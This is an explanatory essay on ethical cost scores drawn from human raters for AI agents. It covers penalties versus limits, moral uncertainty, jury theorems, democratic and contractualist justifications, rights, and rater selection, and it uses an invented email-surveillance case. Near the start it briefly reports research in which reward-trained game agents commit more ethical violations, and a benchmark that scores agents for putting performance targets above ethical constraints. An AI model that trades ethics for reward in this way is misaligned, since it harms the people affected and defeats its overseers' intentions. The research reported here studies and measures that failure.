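# Ethical cost scores from human raters: whose valuations an AI should use, and how to act when the right scoring is uncertain

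## What an ethical cost score is

An ethical cost score is a number representing how wrong or harmful an act is, which an artificial intelligence (AI) system weighs against the value of its task. Developers usually get these scores by asking people, called raters, for their judgments. Obtaining and recording those judgments is called elicitation. A score may be a whole number from 0 to 5, a point on a scale from 0 to 100, or the output of a model trained to imitate raters. This definition doesn't settle whether a score is correct or what would make it correct.

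People want ethical cost scores because of how many AI agents learn. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and the agent gradually finds the behaviour that collects the most reward. If the reward signal leaves out harm to other people, training does not teach the agent to avoid it. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, measured the effect on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games with labels for unethical conduct. An agent trained only for game reward committed about 62 per cent more ethical violations than one choosing at random. The obvious remedy is to add morality to the signal as another goal, either in a separate reward function or in the existing one. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call this idea sensible but very general, and complain that it often leaves unclear when an agent's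 behaviour counts as moral.

Raters can give the judgments behind an ethical cost score in several forms. They can judge items one at a time, or look at two and pick the worse. For *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States judged, in English, how harmful various prompts to an AI were. Judges can also work from a written rubric. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an agent gets 3 or more out of 5 if it puts its performance target ahead of ethical or safety constraints in a way that affects the results. Sometimes a language model does the scoring and people only check it. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared a model's ethics grades with crowdworkers' ratings of 74 proposals and found a rank correlation of 0.57. This is moderate agreement with lay people, since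 the crowdworkers were not ethicists.

### A running example

The following case, including its raters and their scores, is invented. A company lets an AI manage its email, and the AI learns from an employee's private messages that he falsified a safety inspection. It can report him to management, confront him, or stay silent. Three groups of raters score the ethical cost of each option on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the highest).

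| Group | Share of raters | Report him | Confront him | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| C | 25% | 5 | 45 | 100 |

A higher number means a worse act, so raters in Group C consider silence about as bad as the scale allows, while those in Group A see little wrong with it. The table lists only ethical costs, not how much each act is worth to the company, and it doesn't show which group, if any, is right.

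Putting wrongness on a scale is a little odd. Knoks and Slavkovik, following the philosopher Berker, point out that good and bad come in degrees and allow a neutral state, whereas right and wrong do not. On that view, a scale from 0 to 100 measures how bad an act is, and someone still has to choose the score at which an act counts as wrong.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide the process into three steps. Moral evaluation gives each option some moral standing, moral assessment sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, and moral decision picks one of the permissible options. Their example is an AI moderator that must decide whether to censor the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child, which is one consideration in favour of censoring it. It is also in the public domain and a historical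 document, which are two considerations in favour of leaving it up. Even with these evaluations fixed, the verdict depends on the rule for permissibility. If an option needs at least two favourable considerations, only leaving the picture up is permissible. If a single unfavourable consideration is enough to veto an option, neither is permissible.

Drawing the line also discards information. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), an early attempt to steer game-playing agents, used a language model to score each action for immorality, then applied a fixed threshold to the score to reduce noise. An action just over the threshold was therefore treated the same as an atrocity.

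### Penalty and limit

An ethical cost can enter an agent's choice in two ways. Write V(a) for the task value of an act a, and C(a) for its ethical cost. Under a penalty, the agent picks the act with the highest value of

V(a) − λ · C(a),

where λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that fixes how much task value one point of ethical cost is worth. Under a limit, the agent picks

the act with the highest V(a) among those with C(a) ≤ d,

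where d is the most ethical cost that the developer will allow.

A penalty on ethical cost and a limit on it can lead to different choices. Suppose an AI that writes sales letters has three drafts. The honest letter has a task value of 30 and an ethical cost of 0. A letter that omits a drawback of the product has a value of 40 and a cost of 30, and a letter that lies has a value of 100 and a cost of 60. If the penalty is λ times the cost, the lie wins when λ is 1, with a score of 40 against 30 for the honest letter and 10 for the omission. The honest letter wins when λ is 2. The omission never wins, because it beats the honest letter only if λ is below one third and the lie only if λ is above 2. A limit of 30 on the cost selects the omission. A developer may not want that letter, but one who has decided that a cost of 30 is tolerable cannot express that decision through any value of λ here.

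Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen when the options form a continuous range. In their example, the limit has no effect with any fixed coefficient below 1, every coefficient above 1 sacrifices far more performance than the limit requires, and no coefficient gives the best solution within the limit. They also trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70 per cent. They tried twenty penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. A method that adjusts the coefficient throughout training hit it with fifteen of twenty settings. They concede that a finer search might have found a working coefficient, and the task did not involve ethics, so the experiment is evidence only about tuning.

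Their point about accountability applies more directly to ethics. λ has no meaning of its own because it depends on the units of the task value and the cost. Lowering it relaxes a moral requirement, but in a project's records the change looks like routine tuning. With a limit, others can check whether the system stayed within it, and anyone can see when a developer raises it.

Even Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. They also acknowledge that a system can stay within a limit on its training data and exceed it on new data, though penalties do no better there. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes penalties as a way to meet a limit approximately, and reports that this is much more robust in practice than trying to meet it exactly.

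Ethical cost scores fit neither description neatly. Some costs are matters of degree, such as the cost of a curt reply to a colleague, while others belong to acts that most people would forbid outright. A scale from 0 to 100 also has no built-in threshold. Nobody asked the raters in the email case at what cost an act becomes unacceptable, so a developer who wants a limit must get d from somewhere else. If d is 30, an act with a cost of 29 is as acceptable as one with a cost of 1. If every available act has a cost above d, the rule permits none of them, and the agent needs a fallback. The fallbacks Baum and Slavkovik list are choosing the least objectionable option, asking a human, and deferring the action.

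Working systems combine the two devices. An agent that Mujtaba and colleagues used for comparison subtracts a fixed penalty from an action's value whenever a model's harm score for it passes a threshold. Conversely, a training method can use an adjustable penalty to enforce a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this with a language model's average harm score, raising λ while the score was over the limit and lowering it once the score was under.

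For an agent that acts many times in a row, V and C become totals over a whole course of action. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule that tells it what to do in each situation. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the limit in this setting as finding the policy that maximises utility among all those that satisfy the norms. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) reverses this by having the agent look for the policy with the least moral cost, subject to a budget for everything else. Without the budget, an agent could keep doing good deeds and never finish its job, for instance by donating to charity until it is bankrupt.

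Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *MoralityGym* that scalar rewards and binary constraints miss how people rank conflicting norms, so they rank the norms explicitly. In one of their test cases, a variant of the trolley problem, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one bystander onto the track. If "do no personal harm" ranks above "minimise harm", it gets a weight of 200 against 1, and an improvement of one hundredth on the higher norm then outweighs any possible gain on the lower one. The objection is fair to a crude score but weaker against scores in general, because their own final result is also a single number, between 0 and 1, with the ranking built into its weights.

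### Uncertainty about facts and about morality

So far each act has had a known ethical cost. In practice the AI may be unsure of the cost because it is unsure of the facts. It may not know whether the uninspected equipment is dangerous, or whether management would act on a report. People usually represent such doubt with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

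The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the role of credences with a case from the philosopher Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, and her credence that B is the cure is 0.5, then B has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. C also has an expected value of 0, while A has one of 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would turn out better. If she instead chose a drug because it was the most likely to be best, she would prescribe B or C and take a 0.5 chance of killing him.

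Moral uncertainty is doubt that would remain even if all such facts were known. Suppose the AI knows exactly how dangerous the equipment is and what every person would do after a report. It could still be unsure whether the privacy of the messages matters more than the safety of the employee's colleagues. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, uses the term "moral uncertaintism" for the view that people should handle this doubt more or less as they handle doubt about facts. They would have credences in moral views and let those credences guide action. Some philosophers reject this view and hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever her credence in them.

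### Three kinds of aggregation

Turning many judgments into one choice requires more than one kind of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the different moral considerations that bear on one act. A rater who gives 30 to reporting the employee has presumably weighed the exposure of the employee's private messages and the likely loss of his job against the protection of his colleagues. Baum and Slavkovik set a few minimal conditions for doing this with explicit numbers. For example, the value of a single consideration should pass through unchanged, and adding a morally neutral consideration should not change the result. A sum meets both conditions, but an average fails the second because an extra zero pulls it towards zero.

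Social aggregation combines the judgments of different people. If five neighbours score the cost of a noisy party at 10, 10, 20, 20 and 90, the mean is 30 and the median is 20, so the party's final score depends on the rule used to combine the scores as well as on the neighbours. Baum and Slavkovik argue that no choice of rule is morally neutral.

Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the factual or moral possibilities that one cannot rule out. Jill's calculation is an example with uncertain facts. An AI that plans menus might instead be uncertain about morality, with a credence of 0.9 that serving fish has an ethical cost of 0 and a credence of 0.1 that the cost is 50. Weighting each cost by its credence gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5. Baum and Slavkovik define uncertainty aggregation as a weighted sum of this kind over possible situations and moral views together, though they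 allow that other approaches may exist.

Social and uncertainty aggregation are easy to confuse because the same percentages can serve as weights in both. In the email case, 45 per cent of the raters fell into Group A. A credence of 0.45 in Group A's scoring would be a judgment about how likely that scoring is to be right, one that can't be made just by counting raters.

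## What human ratings can show about right and wrong

In the email case, Groups A and B, who make up three quarters of the raters, think reporting the employee is worse than staying silent. This is a fact about the raters, and people who want an AI to act on such facts disagree about why they should matter. Some think a large majority is probably right. Others think an AI should follow what people want whether or not they are right. Some are more cautious and treat ratings as first thoughts that need correcting. Contractualists, who explain morality through agreement, use ratings to look for terms that everyone could accept.

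### Ratings as evidence of moral truth

The best-known argument for trusting a crowd is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. People vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of picking the correct answer, and the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If the number of voters n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

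(n choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. Here k is the number of voters who are right, and "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k people out of n.

Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right if each rater is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. Suppose each rater is independently right 60 per cent of the time. With three raters, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 raters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

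The ratings don't show whether raters tend to be right or wrong. Raters who are right 75 per cent of the time would be expected to split 75 to 25, and so would raters who are right 25 per cent of the time. Someone can check a crowd's guesses about the weight of an ox by weighing the ox, but nobody has a similar way to check raters' answers about whether to report the employee. A developer could test raters on moral questions that almost everyone considers settled, but a good result might be weak evidence that they are right about the hard ones.

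Shared bias violates the other assumption, independence. Suppose 101 raters judge many cases. In four fifths of the cases, each rater has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The remaining fifth concern a minority whom all the raters grew up despising, and each rater has only a 20 per cent chance of being right about those. Every rater is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But the majority is right in about 80 per cent of cases, instead of the 98 per cent expected if the raters erred independently, because it gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the others wrong. A million raters would do no better, and strong agreement does not help to find the errors. About 71 of the 101 raters typically agree on an ordinary case, while about 81 agree on the wrong answer in a case about the minority.

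People usually draw two conclusions from Condorcet, that larger groups are more reliable and that huge groups are practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both as controversial. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, accept the first but reject the second because they think it rests on unjustified premises. The invented raters fit this view, since 101 of them do better than one (80 per cent against 60), but adding more brings no further improvement. Dietrich and Spiekermann also see a basic tension between competence and independence. For example, giving all the raters the same careful briefing may make each more competent, but if the briefing is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

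Some biases might be common to everyone. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped human values for survival and reproduction, which gives people reason to doubt that those values are accurate. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad count these arguments among the best empirically motivated ones for changing one's values. If such an argument succeeds against some value, recruiting raters from more countries will not remove the error.

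Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add two difficulties. A defender of expert rule can apply the same theorem to a vote among experts only. The theorem also assumes that the question has an objectively correct answer, but many people turn to the public because they doubt that moral questions have one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread training method, makes a similar assumption. People compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes everyone's answers reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. This does little harm if Group C's 100 for silence is a slip, but if it expresses a considered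 view about safety, the method wrongly treats a moral disagreement as a measurement error. Conitzer and colleagues expect diverse feedback to be more accurate, but they make that claim about questions of truthfulness, where someone can often check the answer.

### Ratings as a record of what people want

Someone who gives up on moral truth still has a reason to ask people for their views. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a procedural justification, which is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them and it would be unfair for AI designers to impose their own ethics on everyone else. (He is not the Kevin Baum who wrote with Steingrüber and with Slavkovik.) Social choice theory, which studies how to derive group decisions from individual views, can then be used to combine the answers. Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach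 to produce fairer systems that more people will accept.

Seth Baum points out that this procedural justification is hard to reconcile with the appeal to wise crowds. Anyone who claims that crowds get better results needs a standard of "better". The claim is circular if that standard is the crowd's own view, and any other standard requires someone to have already chosen a moral view, which this justification was supposed to avoid.

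Steingrüber and Baum examine why people's say in an AI's moral constraints should matter. If people knew which moral constraints were correct, a developer could justify an AI's constraints by pointing to the proof. Nobody has such a proof, so supporters of a democratic approach hope to offer a political justification instead. The need for one is greatest where an AI coerces people. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its owner no more than a vegan shop coerces a customer, provided she can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, whoever set its constraints has restricted her freedom.

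By that test, the email case is serious. Neither the employee nor his colleagues chose the AI that reads his messages. He can't avoid its decision by switching to a competitor, and their safety may depend on it.

Steingrüber and Baum say that defenders of the democratic argument must show that an AI's constraints can coerce people, that this coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way. They find problems at every step. A fair vote already assumes that people are equal and free, so someone who rejects those assumptions can reject the result. Everyone affected may also agree on too little to regulate an AI, and if a developer adds more, the threat of coercion returns. Experts might reduce coercion by ensuring that several differently aligned AIs are available, or justify their choice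 through a rule for acting under moral uncertainty.

Having many raters does not make ratings democratic. Steingrüber and Baum treat crowdsourcing and reinforcement learning from human feedback as techniques for getting values into a machine. A company can use either with judgments from a handful of specialists or from an entire affected population with a real vote, so choosing a technique does not settle who should have a say. A few hundred paid annotators whom nobody elected and who will never encounter the AI supply data, but they have no obvious authority over the people it affects.

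Making an AI's ethics depend on what people currently want is also risky. Seth Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone could bias the AI by changing the society whose values it aggregates, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide. After a genocide, the AI would follow the survivors' wishes exactly, and objecting to that would require a moral standard that does not come from the survivors.

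### Ratings as raw material for considered judgment

A rating given in ten seconds on a phone may be a poor guide even to what the rater thinks. The philosopher John Rawls proposed starting from considered judgments, which people make calmly, with confidence and without a personal stake. He then proposed looking for principles that would explain those judgments and, where a principle and a judgment conflict, revising whichever seems less credible on reflection until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

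A rater might score lying to a dying patient about her prognosis at 10, and lying to a healthy patient about his at 80. She might explain the difference by saying that the dying patient can no longer act on the truth. That principle implies that lying to a prisoner about his appeal is also harmless once the appeal has failed. If she can't accept this, she has to revise the principle or the score of 10. Her first scores matter because without them there would be nothing to explain, but she can revise any of them.

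Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory defines a wrong act as one that an ideal observer would disapprove of. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, is impartial, consistent and free of distorting emotion, and is otherwise a normal human being. On this view, a rating is better evidence the closer the rater is to this ideal. A rater who doesn't know what the falsified inspection was for, or who is the employee's cousin, should count for less, however many others agree with him.

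Seth Baum doubts that idealisation reliably improves people's values. He discusses coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum's counterexample is David Benatar, a philosopher who concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong and humanity should die out. Few people would regard that as an improvement on the common-sense view he presumably started with. A designer must also decide whether people should reflect alone or in groups, which can suffer from groupthink, and what to do with contradictions that remain after reflection.

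The example damages Rawls's method less than it damages a process that accepts whatever a principle implies. In reflective equilibrium, a conclusion that seems appalling counts against the principle that produced it, and many readers of Benatar reject one of his premises for that reason. Baum's other point still applies. People with different starting points could reach different equilibria, and someone would then have to choose between them.

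### Ratings as a guide to terms people could accept

T. M. Scanlon, whose version of contractualism is the most influential in moral philosophy, holds that an act is wrong if any principles that permit it are ones someone could reasonably reject. He compares the strength of each person's objection, so a large number of people with trivial complaints can't simply outvote one person with a serious one. A contractualist would want to know what the employee could say against being reported, and what a colleague working beside the uninspected equipment could say against silence. The raters' scores are a poor substitute for these objections and help only so far as they reflect them.

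In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply this concern for justification to AI. They find two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when several parties have competing claims. They also think the usual justification for these targets is of the wrong kind. They propose instead that AI should follow principles that emerge from fair processes, and argue that such principles meet the standard of public justification. Ratings could inform such a process, for instance by showing where people disagree, but they could not replace it, because the principles are justified by how people arrived at them.

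Negotiation among everyone affected by a decision is slow and usually impossible, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI approximate the agreement they would reach. The AI might simulate a negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a stored rule. It would spend more effort on the approximation when more is at stake.

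In the version published in 2026, Levine and colleagues suggest one way of measuring the ideal agreement. For an arrangement x among N people, they multiply the gains:

Δu₁(x) · Δu₂(x) · … · Δu_N(x),

where Δu_i(x) is how much better off person i is than without cooperation. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 9 and 1, while another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger total, 10 against 8, but the second has the larger product, 16 against 9. Multiplying favours agreements from which everyone gains something substantial. The AI then picks the method of approximation with the highest expected product, minus the cost of using that method. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who would do well without any agreement gains less from a given deal than someone who is desperate, and can hold out for more.

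On this account, training on human judgments is one of the low-effort approximations, because it stores precedents that the AI can apply to similar cases. But a rater working alone has not negotiated with anyone, so treating her score as a stored agreement assumes she gave other people's interests the weight they would have had in a real agreement.

Stored precedents also fail in unusual cases, and Levine and colleagues built tests for this weakness. In the hard cases, an AI can benefit everyone only by breaking a familiar rule, such as not interfering with someone's property without permission. The owner can't be asked but would consent, because he benefits too. In the easy cases, only the rule-breaker gains, and not by much, so the rule and a simulated negotiation give the same answer. A high ethical cost for interfering with property would work in the easy cases but mislead the AI in the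 hard ones. Levine and colleagues labelled the correct answers themselves, so the test measures how well a model reproduces their idea of the bargain, not whether the bargain is right.

A negotiation between self-interested people may also be the wrong ideal. Gabriel and Franklin are both among Levine's co-authors, but their *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* proposes a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. This would reduce the advantage of people who would lose little by walking away. It would also bring the method closer to Rawls and Firth, so it would share their difficulty in saying which reflection counts as impartial.

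### From "judged wrong" to "wrong"

David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. It is easy to make the same move with ethical cost scores. If most raters judged reporting worse than silence, it does not logically follow that reporting is worse, or that an AI ought to stay silent.

Ratings can still be evidence about right and wrong, just as a witness's statement can be good evidence of guilt without implying it. But drawing a moral conclusion from ratings requires a further premise, which differs between accounts of the ratings. A defender of the jury theorem must assume that raters are competent, while someone who defends the use of ratings on democratic grounds must assume that an AI ought to follow the judgments of the people it affects. Both premises are open to dispute, and the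 second is itself a moral claim that no survey can establish, because even unanimous support would show only that people judge it to be true.

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgments that returned a verdict on almost any act a user described. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat and co-authors criticised building models that return moral verdicts on arbitrary text. One problem is that a user who reads "it's wrong" receives a moral verdict, even if the developers only meant to predict what crowdworkers would say. Such a model also inherits the crowdworkers' blind spots, and the user has nobody to ask for reasons.

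Jiang and colleagues started from the crowd because, as they argue in a passage that Steingrüber and Baum quote, a top-down approach would force scientists to impose their own values on the system, which is not an appropriate role for scientists alone. That is a fair objection to a small team writing moral rules for everyone, but it does not show that the crowd's answers are right, and the team still chooses the crowd and the questions. A system can avoid part of the criticism if it only reports, for example, that 70 per cent of a named group of raters found an act wrong, and leaves the verdict to the user. An AI that uses the score to decide what to do cannot avoid the criticism this way, because acting on the score treats it as a guide to what ought to happen.

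### Values that resist one scale, and rights that resist being costs

Some critics object to using numbers at all. Suppose an archivist's AI must either publish a dead poet's love letters, which would invade the poet's privacy, or withhold them, which would leave the historical record less complete. A rater may think that neither act is worse but deny that they are equally bad. If they were equally bad, adding one more embarrassing page to the publication would make it the worse act. If she still can't say which is worse after that change, no pair of numbers represents her view. Philosophers call values that lack a common measure in this way incommensurable.

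Baum and Slavkovik allow for this. In their account, an evaluation can be a list of scores, one for each kind of value, and a rule can rank the values so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. Another rule might put freedom of expression ahead of privacy only where there is an overriding public interest. They also deny that moral considerations must be expressed as quantities. Defenders of a single score can reply that the AI must still publish the letters or withhold them, and that a list only postpones the comparison. This is a good argument for having some way to decide, but it doesn't show that the deciding score measures how wrong each act is.

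Rights raise a different problem, because Robert Nozick described them as limits on how anyone may pursue a goal ("side constraints"), not as quantities to trade against it. Suppose raters give killing a patient a cost of 90 and letting one die a cost of 20, and a hospital's AI chooses the option with the lowest total cost. It won't kill one patient to provide organs for four others, because letting four die has a total cost of only 80, but it will kill one to save five, because letting five die has a cost of 100. Raising the cost of killing to 900 only increases the number of patients who must be at risk before the AI will kill one to save them.

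An infinite cost would prevent this, but if every option has even a tiny chance of violating a right, every option has an infinite expected cost and the AI can't distinguish between them. Seth Baum points out that people's protected values, which they refuse to trade off against anything, can also conflict. One person may think nobody should be allowed to pollute excessively, and another that nobody should be told how to drive. Giving both views infinite weight leads to deadlock, while capping the scale distorts what both people believe. A score of 100 out of 100 could then mean either "very bad" or "never".

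The more promising reply is to let rights set limits, as in the constrained choice described earlier, and to use costs only to choose among the remaining acts. Raters can still help set the limits if asked whether an act is ever permissible instead of how bad it is. Limits have attractions for developers too. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) says that deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, looks like an attractive choice for governing AI partly because it is popular and relatively tractable technically. But he argues that an AI governed by it need not be especially safe.

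Some rights also concern who gets to decide. Baum and Slavkovik cite Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which leaves certain matters to the individual whatever everyone else prefers. Someone who considers nudity wrong may want her own phone to block it. Averaging her view with other people's would violate her autonomy, even if the resulting score captured the public's view perfectly.

### The moral choices that remain with the developer

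Seth Baum argues that developers can't avoid moral philosophy by asking the public, because society has no single aggregate view to find. Developers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the decisions determine how the AI would work out an answer.

The way people's values are measured can change the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6 per cent to infinity. A negative rate means that future gains matter more than present ones, and an infinite rate means that they don't matter at all. Part of the spread arises because the studies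 asked about different goods, such as money and health, but much of it appears to come from how they asked.

How views are combined can matter just as much. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and the same rankings produce a different winner under each of three well-known voting rules.

Baum and Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion about systems that learn from human feedback. In their view, social aggregation moves moral choices without removing them, and often hides them inside a trained model or a poorly defined procedure. They explicitly disagree with Conitzer and colleagues here, but Conitzer and colleagues also want developers to address whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They recommend social choice theory because researchers in that field have studied those questions for decades. The theory can't determine which properties of a voting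 rule matter most in a given case. That is a moral judgment, and Baum and Slavkovik want developers to make it openly and remain willing to revise it.

Moving a choice elsewhere can still be worthwhile. Seth Baum concedes that social choice may reduce how far designers impose their own views. A developer gives up much of her control over the verdict if she fixes the voting rule before seeing any ratings, but if she waits until she has seen the 23 rankings, she can pick whichever of the three rules produces the winner she prefers.

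### What it means for the scores to be wrong

Suppose every rater in a country scores the ethical cost of caning schoolchildren at 5 out of 100, and a visitor says the score is wrong. What she means depends on what she thinks moral claims are about.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. On this view, a score of 5 for caning is wrong if caning is in fact much worse than that, even if every rater agrees on the score and would still agree after a lifetime of reflection. A whole society can therefore be mistaken, but the mistake would be hard to detect because every method of checking relies on someone's moral judgment.

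A constructivist thinks moral truths depend on the outcome of some suitable procedure, such as reasoning from an impartial standpoint or agreeing on principles under fair conditions. The score is wrong if that procedure would produce a different one. Raters who have never asked how the rule looks to a child have probably not carried out the procedure. Constructivists can still disagree about the score because they disagree about the procedure.

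For a relativist, moral claims are true or false relative to a framework, such as a society's standards. If the ratings accurately express this country's standards, the score is correct relative to them, and the visitor is judging by her own. The relativist can still find errors, since the survey may have reached only headteachers, the raters may have misread the scale, or the score may conflict with standards the raters hold more firmly. But the relativist can't say that the country's deepest standards are mistaken by a measure independent of every framework.

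Steingrüber and Baum think it reasonable to be unsure whether moral facts exist, whether the same ones hold for everyone, and whether anyone can know them. A developer who shares this uncertainty can still look for errors that matter whatever the answers are. If the raters gave caning a 5 because they falsely believed it leaves no lasting harm, a realist has a reason to distrust their judgment, a constructivist can fault their reasoning, and a relativist can point out that they may have misapplied their own standards.

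## Choosing whose ratings count

If the company in the email case averages all its raters' scores, the ethical cost is about 30 for reporting the employee and 36 for staying silent, so the AI reports him. Suppose the company had recruited on a different website and found fewer people from Group C, so that the three groups made up 50, 35 and 15 per cent of the raters. Without any rater changing their scores, the averages would be about 33 for reporting and 27 for silence, and the AI would say nothing.

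Choosing raters partly means deciding who has standing, that is, who is entitled to have their judgment or interests counted in the scores. A person can have one kind of standing without the other. For example, a baby has interests but no judgments, and a paid rater may judge a case that will never affect her.

### Crowdworkers, users, the public and the people affected

Most developers have started with whoever was easiest to hire. Conitzer and colleagues list the recruitment methods in use up to 2024, mainly online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork and contractors such as Scale AI. Crowdworkers are quick and cheap, and a developer can train them, question them again, or drop the careless ones. They also usually have nothing to gain from a particular verdict. But the sample includes only people who want that work at that pay, and they have a reason to give whatever answer they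 expect the client to accept.

Users know what they need from a system, and they can correct it every day with little extra effort. They are less reliable judges of harm to other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. They imagine a developer who does nothing about a recommendation model that keeps people on a social network longer but also makes them more politically polarised. The model is directly aligned but socially misaligned, and scores from the operator alone can't reveal the social misalignment. In the email case, the operator is the company, which may have its own reasons for thinking silence is harmless.

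Using a representative sample of the public keeps the ratings from being skewed by who happens to sign up or who pays. Conitzer and colleagues look for a smaller group whose feedback would lead to roughly the same system as feedback from everyone the AI will affect. They suggest using methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or stratified sampling, which divides a population into groups, for example by age and region, and draws from each. People could also elect their raters, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it again.

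It is hard to choose which population to survey. If one person in a hundred depends on dialysis, a national sample of 1,000 includes about ten such people, and their scores for an AI that schedules dialysis will barely affect the average. Asking only dialysis patients solves that problem. They know what a missed session is like, and they will bear the consequences of a bad rule. But they also compete with other patients for the hospital's money, and may know little about what those patients would lose.

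### Acting for the user or for society

Who should rate also depends on whom the AI is acting for. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls an AI agent that makes decisions on people's behalf a moral proxy. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear whose proxy the agent is. It might act for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the driver of a car, or for someone who settles many such decisions at once, such as a manufacturer or a regulator representing society. Thoma argues that which risks the agent should take depends on whose proxy it is.

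In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. Sending the team to the second accident saves more lives in expectation, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

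Suppose a designer must choose one policy for a hundred such independent choices. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's position, insisting on the certain rescue seems unreasonably cautious.

In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian, while changing lanes carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

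The argument for the designer's view depends on how much better the gamble is on average and how many choices the designer controls. If the gamble in the rescue case had only a 34 per cent chance of saving three people, its expected value would be 1.02 lives, slightly more than the 1 life saved by the certain rescue. But over a hundred choices, the gamble would save fewer people than the certain rescue nearly half the time, and it would take about 27,000 choices to reduce the chance of that to 1 per cent. A designer who controls only a few hundred such choices has much less reason to overrule a cautious user.

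A developer can settle the proxy problem without anyone noticing by choosing what to ask raters. Asking about a single dilemma and then programming the typical answer into every car treats the car as the driver's proxy. Thoma expects this method to build in some of the raters' aversion to risk. If the developer instead described the whole fleet and asked raters to choose between 200 deaths and 300, the same rater might give the opposite answer.

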